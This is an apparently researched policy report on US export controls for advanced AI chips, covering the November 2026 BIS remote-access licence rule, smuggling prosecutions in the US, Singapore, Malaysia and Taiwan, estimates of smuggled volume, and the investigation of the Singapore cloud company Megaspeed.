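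The guidance of 31 May 2026 covered a different route, in which a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary bought the chips itself. Some companies had concluded that this was legal after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports an estimate that subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way, but the figure comes from a single source quoted by the *South China Morning Post*. BIS said that the 2023 licence requirement had applied all along. In June it added, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips.

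BIS said "bona fide" data-centre operators could go on using and servicing chips already installed "until further notice". In *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Baker McKenzie interprets this as relief from the ban on knowingly using illegally exported goods, and points out that BIS never defined "bona fide". After May, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore clearly needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean company.

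### The new licence requirement

BIS's interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies must comply with an interim final rule immediately, while the agency collects comments and may revise it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the government's terminology. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. This is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers.

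The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced AI chips and computers containing them. Suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer these items if they know that the items will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be in any foreign country, and the companies' access can be indirect, for example through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

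"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That threshold equals about 758 Nvidia H100s (15,832 TPP each), which need roughly one megawatt of electricity, or 333 Nvidia B200s (about 36,000 TPP each). Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks would exceed it.

The rule counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit merely by dividing its chips among buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

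If a data centre begins supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.

Data centres that were supplying this much computing power before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS's review can take 90 days or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

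Several news reports applied the 90-day period too widely. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the whole rule takes effect in 90 days, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives the same period to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. New sales have needed licences since 19 November. The only grace period for them is a conditional 30 days for certain shipments already on their way.

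BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption matters to Chinese online retailers and social media companies, which use many chips to run these systems. But the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre operator cannot tell from the contract alone which job a customer is running. The operator may have to monitor the customer's work or accept the customer's promise about how the chips are used.

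### An operator that adds a customer

Suppose a Japanese company owns 3,000 H100s in Osaka that it bought lawfully before the rule. Japanese clients use most of them, and a Chinese games company rents 500. The table shows what happens if the Japanese company then takes on another Chinese-owned customer.

| Arrangement | Computing power supplied to Chinese-owned customers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
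| The games company rents 500 H100s in Osaka | 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP | No |
| A Chinese AI developer's Singapore subsidiary rents another 300 in Osaka | 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP | Yes |
| The subsidiary rents its 300 at the operator's Tokyo site instead | 7,916,000 in Osaka and 4,749,600 in Tokyo | Only if the sites are linked |

In the second row nobody sells or moves a chip. The operator needs American permission because it signed a contract with a new customer.

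The example assumes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds the two customers' computing power together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "companies", but BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity". An operator might therefore argue that each customer counts separately and that both are below the limit. The word "aggregate" in the threshold favours adding them together.

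TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long it can use them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for five years without triggering the requirement. Renting 2,000 for a month would trigger it, even though the five-year rental would provide 21 times as much computing. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer just under the threshold could repeat that in five months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

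### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and owners need one to transfer them within those countries, whoever the eventual customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The rule also restored the older licence requirement for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include the Gulf states.

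Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter or other supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud provider can fill a data centre in Johor without applying to BIS, while a Malaysian competitor there needs a licence for even one server. The November rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's 7 per cent limit on the share of its computing power that an American company may place in one such country. An American provider still needs a licence under § 744.24 if it supplies Chinese customers from Johor above the threshold.

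Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not set out its evidence country by country. The reasons for including the South-East Asian countries are easy to infer, since Chinese companies have rented many chips there and investigators suspect that other chips were sent on to China. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious. Even if the evidence is good, the exemption fits poorly with the stated aim, because an American parent does not by itself prevent a local employee or reseller from diverting chips, though it does give BIS a company within reach of American courts.

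BIS also said it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives Singapore and Malaysia, which want American chips and trade, a reason to check their own data centres.

### A licence that depends on the customer

Section 744.24 is closer to a compute licence than any other US rule in force. It limits total capacity, still applies when the chips change owners, and can require permission for a new use of a machine that has not moved. A data-centre operator has to keep counting how much computing power it supplies to Chinese companies for as long as it has the chips. Most other export limits apply to individual chips and largely end at delivery. The 2022 supercomputer control also covered whole systems, but only those in China.

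However, BIS does not ask what most customers do with the computing power they rent. A Japanese or Saudi company can rent 100,000 H100s in Osaka and train any model it likes without a licence under § 744.24, while a supplier needs a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company for weather forecasting. Recommendation is the only workload the rule treats differently. This approach suits a policy meant to keep computing power from a rival, since anything a Chinese company trains might help the Chinese state. A regulator worried about the model itself would need to know the size and purpose of each training run, which BIS does not collect from customers outside the restricted countries.

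The rule also does not cover chips in the United States. A chip that an American company installs in Virginia needs no licence under § 744.24, even if a Chinese customer rents it. Other controls, such as those on weapons programmes and listed companies, may still apply to the customer, but the 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap.

Within its scope, the rule still treats renting more leniently than earlier rules treat owning. A Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for its own site in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, however few it orders. If it rents the same chips from a local operator, its supplier needs no licence under § 744.24 for the first 757 and gets case-by-case review for any more.

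### Knowledge, linked sites and past contracts

Because the requirement depends on what a supplier or operator knows, a Chinese developer has a reason to rent through intermediaries. It could set up a company in Dubai that rents from a reseller in Singapore, which rents from the data centre. BIS anticipated this by covering indirect access and requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users. These duties should catch careless operators and poorly disguised customers, but they will do less against a convincing front company, since a cloud provider cannot compel a customer's owners to reveal themselves.

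Honest companies can also be hard to classify. Baker McKenzie noted in June that BIS had never settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which matters for joint ventures. A start-up that Chinese founders own personally and run from Singapore may have no Chinese parent company.

The test for linked data centres can be both too strict and too easy to avoid. Large cloud providers routinely connect their sites for backup and load balancing, so a provider with small Chinese customers in ten countries could cross the threshold even though none of those customers could train a large model. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could also cut the links between its sites to stay below the limit. The rule would still have some effect, because unlinked sites are poorly suited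 to training one large model together. But a developer can easily divide other work, such as answering users' questions or generating training data, among several sites. It could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would see the total. BIS could fix this by counting the chips each customer rents across all suppliers, but it would then need reports from every supplier.

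Bureaucracy Times also questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule. A customs officer can in principle open a crate of chips, but a login from Shenzhen to Osaka crosses no checkpoint, and the operator's customer records are in Japan. BIS therefore makes operators do the checking and threatens their future supply of chips, which it can cut off without a foreign court's help. This threat is serious for a cloud company that must buy each new generation of chips to stay competitive, but weak against a company that intends to buy chips once, rent them out for a few years and close. In early December the rule was two weeks old and existing operators still had more than two months to comply, so there was no enforcement record to judge it by.

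BIS's authority over existing services is less certain than its authority over new sales. If an operator bought its chips and signed its Chinese customers before November, it may have made no export or transfer since then for BIS to license. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with future restrictions instead of declaring them in violation. A critic could also argue that the House would not have needed to pass a bill authorising BIS to control remote access if the agency already had that power. BIS, which calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", can reply that it regulates the chips and the purposes for which people supply them, as it has long done for weapons programmes, and that the bill would go further by covering access itself.

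The legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely is more contentious. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about it. Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which they had reason to rely, and to the May 2026 assurance that bona fide operators could keep running their chips. The government can answer that the opinions covered the sale of a service, not the export of chips to serve a restricted customer, and that BIS warned in May 2025 that some such exports needed a licence. The operators have the better argument for ordinary commercial work, because that warning was limited to weapons and military intelligence. The dispute also affects who will apply by February, because an operator seeking a licence for its existing Chinese customers must describe those contracts to an agency that may regard them as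 violations. It may prefer to drop the customers.

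## Smuggled chips: prosecutions and estimates of volume

Renting advanced chips abroad was mostly lawful for Chinese companies until November 2026, but shipping them into China without a licence has been illegal since October 2022. Large-scale smuggling seems to have started about a year later. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen reported no public evidence of smuggling on that scale before October 2023, when BIS extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. The timing suggests that some Chinese buyers turned to smugglers when they could no longer lawfully buy near-equivalents of the restricted chips.

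### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison and was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

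The $160 million includes failed smuggling attempts. The plea agreement suggests that 1,776 H100s reached China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

Prosecutors also charged two men who had not pleaded guilty. They accused Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. They accused Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, of conspiring to smuggle. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips by pretending the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then relabelled them with the name of a fake company.

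The announcement does not explain how the investigation began. Prosecutors accuse Yuan of discussing a false story to free a shipment that federal officers had detained. In all, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

The alleged scheme took advantage of the fact that domestic buyers don't need a licence. A smuggler who can pass as an ordinary American customer gets the chips without filing an application that BIS could check.

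### The Supermicro servers

The largest criminal case involves servers from an American manufacturer that prosecutors do not name. Press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw (its co-founder), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei Sun (a broker) with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. They did not charge the company.

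The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a South-East Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Its shippers allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The department alleges that at least $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 and gives no minimum for the rest of the period, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that "most of the servers" went to China.

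Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Before the visit, the defendants allegedly filled the storage site with thousands of dummy servers and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun preparing the dummies. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public, but the department did not disclose in its announcement what first aroused suspicion.

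Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

### The Singapore fraud case and the 917 servers

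Singapore's prosecutors are using fraud law instead of export law. They accuse three officers of the Aperia group of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it ordered. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a different company would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports additional money-laundering charges against the Aperia officers. The police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

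Singapore police had been investigating 22 people and companies since February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where Shi had held senior posts. The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge for each transaction. Police allege that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). All the Singapore cases were still at the charge stage that month.

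*Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the 917 servers at more than $100 million. That is about $109,000 each, which seems too low for servers with eight H100s, so multiplying 917 by eight would probably overstate the number of chips. The servers may also be part of the $390 million in transactions that prosecutors attributed to the wider case in March 2025, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

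Accounts differ on how the case began. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that police had acted on an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, traces it to an American investigation of DeepSeek's chip purchases, but the minister was better placed to know. Shanmugam also said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination, so the Singapore charges do not establish that any of them reached China.

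### Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand

Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit point or worked through local companies (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026). In November 2026 the trade ministry and customs were also checking whether a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had re-exported chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). No charges have come from these investigations, but they have already had an economic effect. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

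In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers stopped one shipment at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. It contained 72 servers worth about $13 million, listed in the paperwork as computer parts (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)).

In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (PBS, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). Supermicro had approved a sale of 130 servers after an audit that prosecutors say was staged, and 74 of the servers allegedly went on to Chinese buyers. The Next Web (2026) reports that Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from its approved list.

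Sellers' checks sometimes work. Within two weeks of the Supermicro indictment, US prosecutors charged three more people with planning to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia said that the accused had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. In the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases, by contrast, prosecutors say that people working for the seller helped deceive its auditors.

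### How much the known cases add up to

Epoch has compiled 12 cases in which people allegedly diverted chips in 2024 and 2025. These cases involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. The table lists the largest, along with the Hao Global case, which has led to convictions.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 | One guilty plea; two other defendants charged |
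| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press allegation; under investigation |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Three brokers described by journalists | 9,200 | Press allegations |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |

The first two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the total, and both figures are uncertain. The Supermicro figure assumes that the full $2.5 billion of servers went to China. If only the $510 million did, the figure would fall to about 29,000 chips, assuming the same mix. Epoch's Megaspeed figure counts chips that the company imported but that Nvidia did not find in Megaspeed's data centres, and these may not be in China. Some of the smaller figures are also estimates. The Aperia and Li Ming rows both come to exactly $25,000 per chip, which suggests that Epoch calculated the number of chips from the value of the orders.

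The smallest American case in the database involves 400 older A100s, or 126 H100-equivalents. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice accused four people of exporting chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a company called Janford Realtor.

The Hao Global chips, the only ones in the table for which guilty pleas give a specific number, make up less than 1 per cent of the total. This small share does not show that smuggling is rare, because courts are slow, some defendants are out of reach, and undetected shipments are not prosecuted.

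### Three estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates the volume of chips smuggled in 2024. Later estimates by Epoch and by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also cover 2025.

| Source | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
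|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

All three estimates are extrapolations. CNAS and Epoch used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for each unknown. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, a real cloud provider acts as a front, buying large volumes directly from server makers and re-exporting some of them.

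CNAS also checked three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Stock figures from some of the sellers implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have advertised the same stock.

Epoch made two estimates. The first starts from the known diversion cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales them up for undetected smuggling. It gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second, which borrows from CNAS, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and gives a median of 700,000.

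ChinaTalk's estimate offers little independent confirmation, because its analyst projected 2025 volumes from the CNAS figure for 2024. Much of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch comes from the type of chip. Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025, and each B200 is worth more than two H100s. Both convert chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a method set out in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

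### Why the ranges are so wide

The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, although a note in the same study puts the upper end at 60. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). These are reasonable comparisons, but neither crime involves moving heavy equipment across a border.

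The count of dealers is no more precise. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but a few very large dealers could change the total considerably.

Epoch averaged the results of its two methods, so its final range is narrower than the range from either one. Averaging makes an estimate more precise only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Several of the same brokers appear in the evidence for both methods, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

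Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on journalists or informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $25,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 128,000 H100s. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through free-trade zones, and some of the servers may have held no controlled chips. But the gap is large, and it supports the view that smugglers moved at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it does not show whether Epoch's median or its lower bound is more accurate.

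### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute and the world's

Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Its other figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million more through lawful imports and domestic production. On that basis, smuggled chips would make up about 19 per cent of the total at the low end of Epoch's range and 57 per cent at the high end. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone was lower, with smuggled chips providing 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training models.

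Smuggling looks much smaller next to world supply. The same 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the global stock at the end of 2025, roughly what the American AI company xAI had. Supply has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Epoch AI finds that new global capacity is doubling every nine months.

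This much smuggling, like China's own chip output, could leave an American lead intact and still be too much for a halt to work. A halt depends on limiting how many chips one developer can gather in one place. One broker reportedly arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, which at 40 per cent efficiency would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If a single buyer received all $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case, those servers could do it in about three months.

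### University purchases in public tenders

Some of the most specific evidence about end users comes from Chinese state procurement records. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model, and that the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China had bought one in December 2022. The United States had put both universities on the Entity List. Tsinghua University, which was not on the list, had bought about 80 A100s since the 2022 controls began.

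In April 2024 Reuters reported tenders showing that ten more Chinese institutions, including parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. The tenders were dated after BIS's October 2023 rule took effect that November. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and that the tenders did not show that its partners had broken the rules.

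That explanation is plausible for many of these purchases. A Chinese dealer could have imported the chips lawfully and sold them later. Selling them to a listed university could still have broken US law, but it would not have been smuggling. The quantities are also tiny compared with the estimates above. The tenders are better evidence that the Entity List does little to restrain sales inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal and a listed university can advertise for them openly.

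### Smuggling, weaker chips and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained computing power in several ways, and better enforcement would affect each differently. Their use of an advanced chip is not always a failure of enforcement, though public debate often treats it as one.

| Route | Legal position | Effect of better enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling controlled chips into China | Illegal | Would reduce it directly |
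| Buying chips below the limits, such as the H20 before April 2025 | Lawful without a licence | None; BIS would have to lower the limits |
| Renting chips abroad | Mostly lawful until November 2026; suppliers now need a licence above a threshold | Would reduce only rentals above the threshold |

China bought nearly $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch. Those chips are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, a third of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. The sales were legal at the time, so customs officers could not have stopped them. Epoch's smuggling estimate also excludes rented chips.

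The dies that TSMC made for Huawei do not fit any of these categories. They were enough for about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, but stopping them required checks at the foundry rather than at the border.

Buyers can also switch between smuggled chips and other sources of computing power. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when it lifted the restriction. A crackdown on smuggling would therefore push some buyers towards rented or Chinese chips, and China would lose less computing power than the smuggling estimates imply. A crackdown would also do little about chips already in China. Catching a smuggler often reveals years of earlier shipments, but by then the servers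 are usually in China, where American officials cannot seize them.

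## Megaspeed, inspections and chips that report their location

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. The US government began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations but did not specifically restrict its purchases until November 2026. The case shows that enforcement can be slow even when officials suspect a buyer early, and that chips are hard to count after a sale.

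Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and Nvidia made it an approved partner within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that it also sent some chips to China. An investigation had been going on for two years when it drew public attention.

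### From first suspicion to the Entity List

Most of the dates below come from a joint statement with the Commerce Department that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November.

| Date | Step | New legal limit on supplying Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | None |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | None |
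| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | None; Nvidia's own decision |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officials inspect a Megaspeed site and interview Alice Huang | None |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | None |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries | Licence for advanced chips |
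| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | Licence for every item under the EAR, with a presumption of denial |

BIS listed the company between 23 and 35 months after the investigation began; the exact figure is unclear because the statement does not give the starting month. BIS agents had visited in person 17 months before the listing.

BIS can list a company without proving a violation, so the law does not explain the delay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule cites only a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes the decision and does not have to consult the public. BIS could also have sent suppliers an "is informed" letter, the tool it used to restrict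 Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

BIS's delay in listing Megaspeed has several possible explanations. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often prefer not to alert a suspect, although Megaspeed had known of the government's interest since the June 2025 inspection. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the listing was BIS's first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. The United States and China agreed a trade truce that autumn, so Megaspeed may have benefited from a general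 pause in listings. The timing suggests that publicity ended the delay, since BIS acted 11 days after Jensen Huang resigned and the government had announced no new finding against the company.

The truce also affected how BIS wrote the listing. A September 2025 rule would have automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, but the government suspended it that November. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*. BIS therefore had to name each related company it wanted to restrict. The seven include Speedmatrix, which is Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which CNBC identified as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its rights.

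The listing had an effect beyond its legal terms. The data-centre operator DayOne cut its ties with Speedmatrix afterwards, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), although an Entity List entry does not forbid renting a building to a listed company.

### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. These figures come from Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

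Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said it "counted every one". Nvidia has not published how many it found in those warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. No government has published its own count, so the public evidence depends on an audit by Nvidia, which had earned a great deal of money from Megaspeed.

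Even the number of chips sold to Megaspeed is uncertain. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, which build them into computers and sell those to other companies. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through server makers was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 chips that the auditors could not find. If the manufacturer does not know how many chips a customer has received, an inspector cannot tell whether any are missing.

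Stanciuc also reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. The chips were worth about $787 million and had the computing power of roughly 40,000 H100s. Nvidia says Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but $787 million would be a very large sum for spare parts. Megaspeed may instead have bought the chips from a server maker or reseller that already had them. Nvidia's "no sell" list was a company policy, and until November 2026 no rule aimed at Megaspeed stopped others from supplying it.

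BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 and reportedly found servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running (Tom's Hardware, *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*). In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the company's local office at the FBI's request and found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*).

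### What nobody has proved

There is no public proof that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The Entity List rule does not state that diversion took place, and no US charges against the company had been reported by late November. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

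Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into six other people and Megaspeed continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

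An anonymous Indonesian official made the most direct allegation, telling Soeriaatmadja that investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. It is hard to believe that private jets carried the full amount. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50,000 chips in such servers would weigh around 800 tonnes. The unpacked racks are consistent with diversion, but also with a data centre that the company planned and never built.

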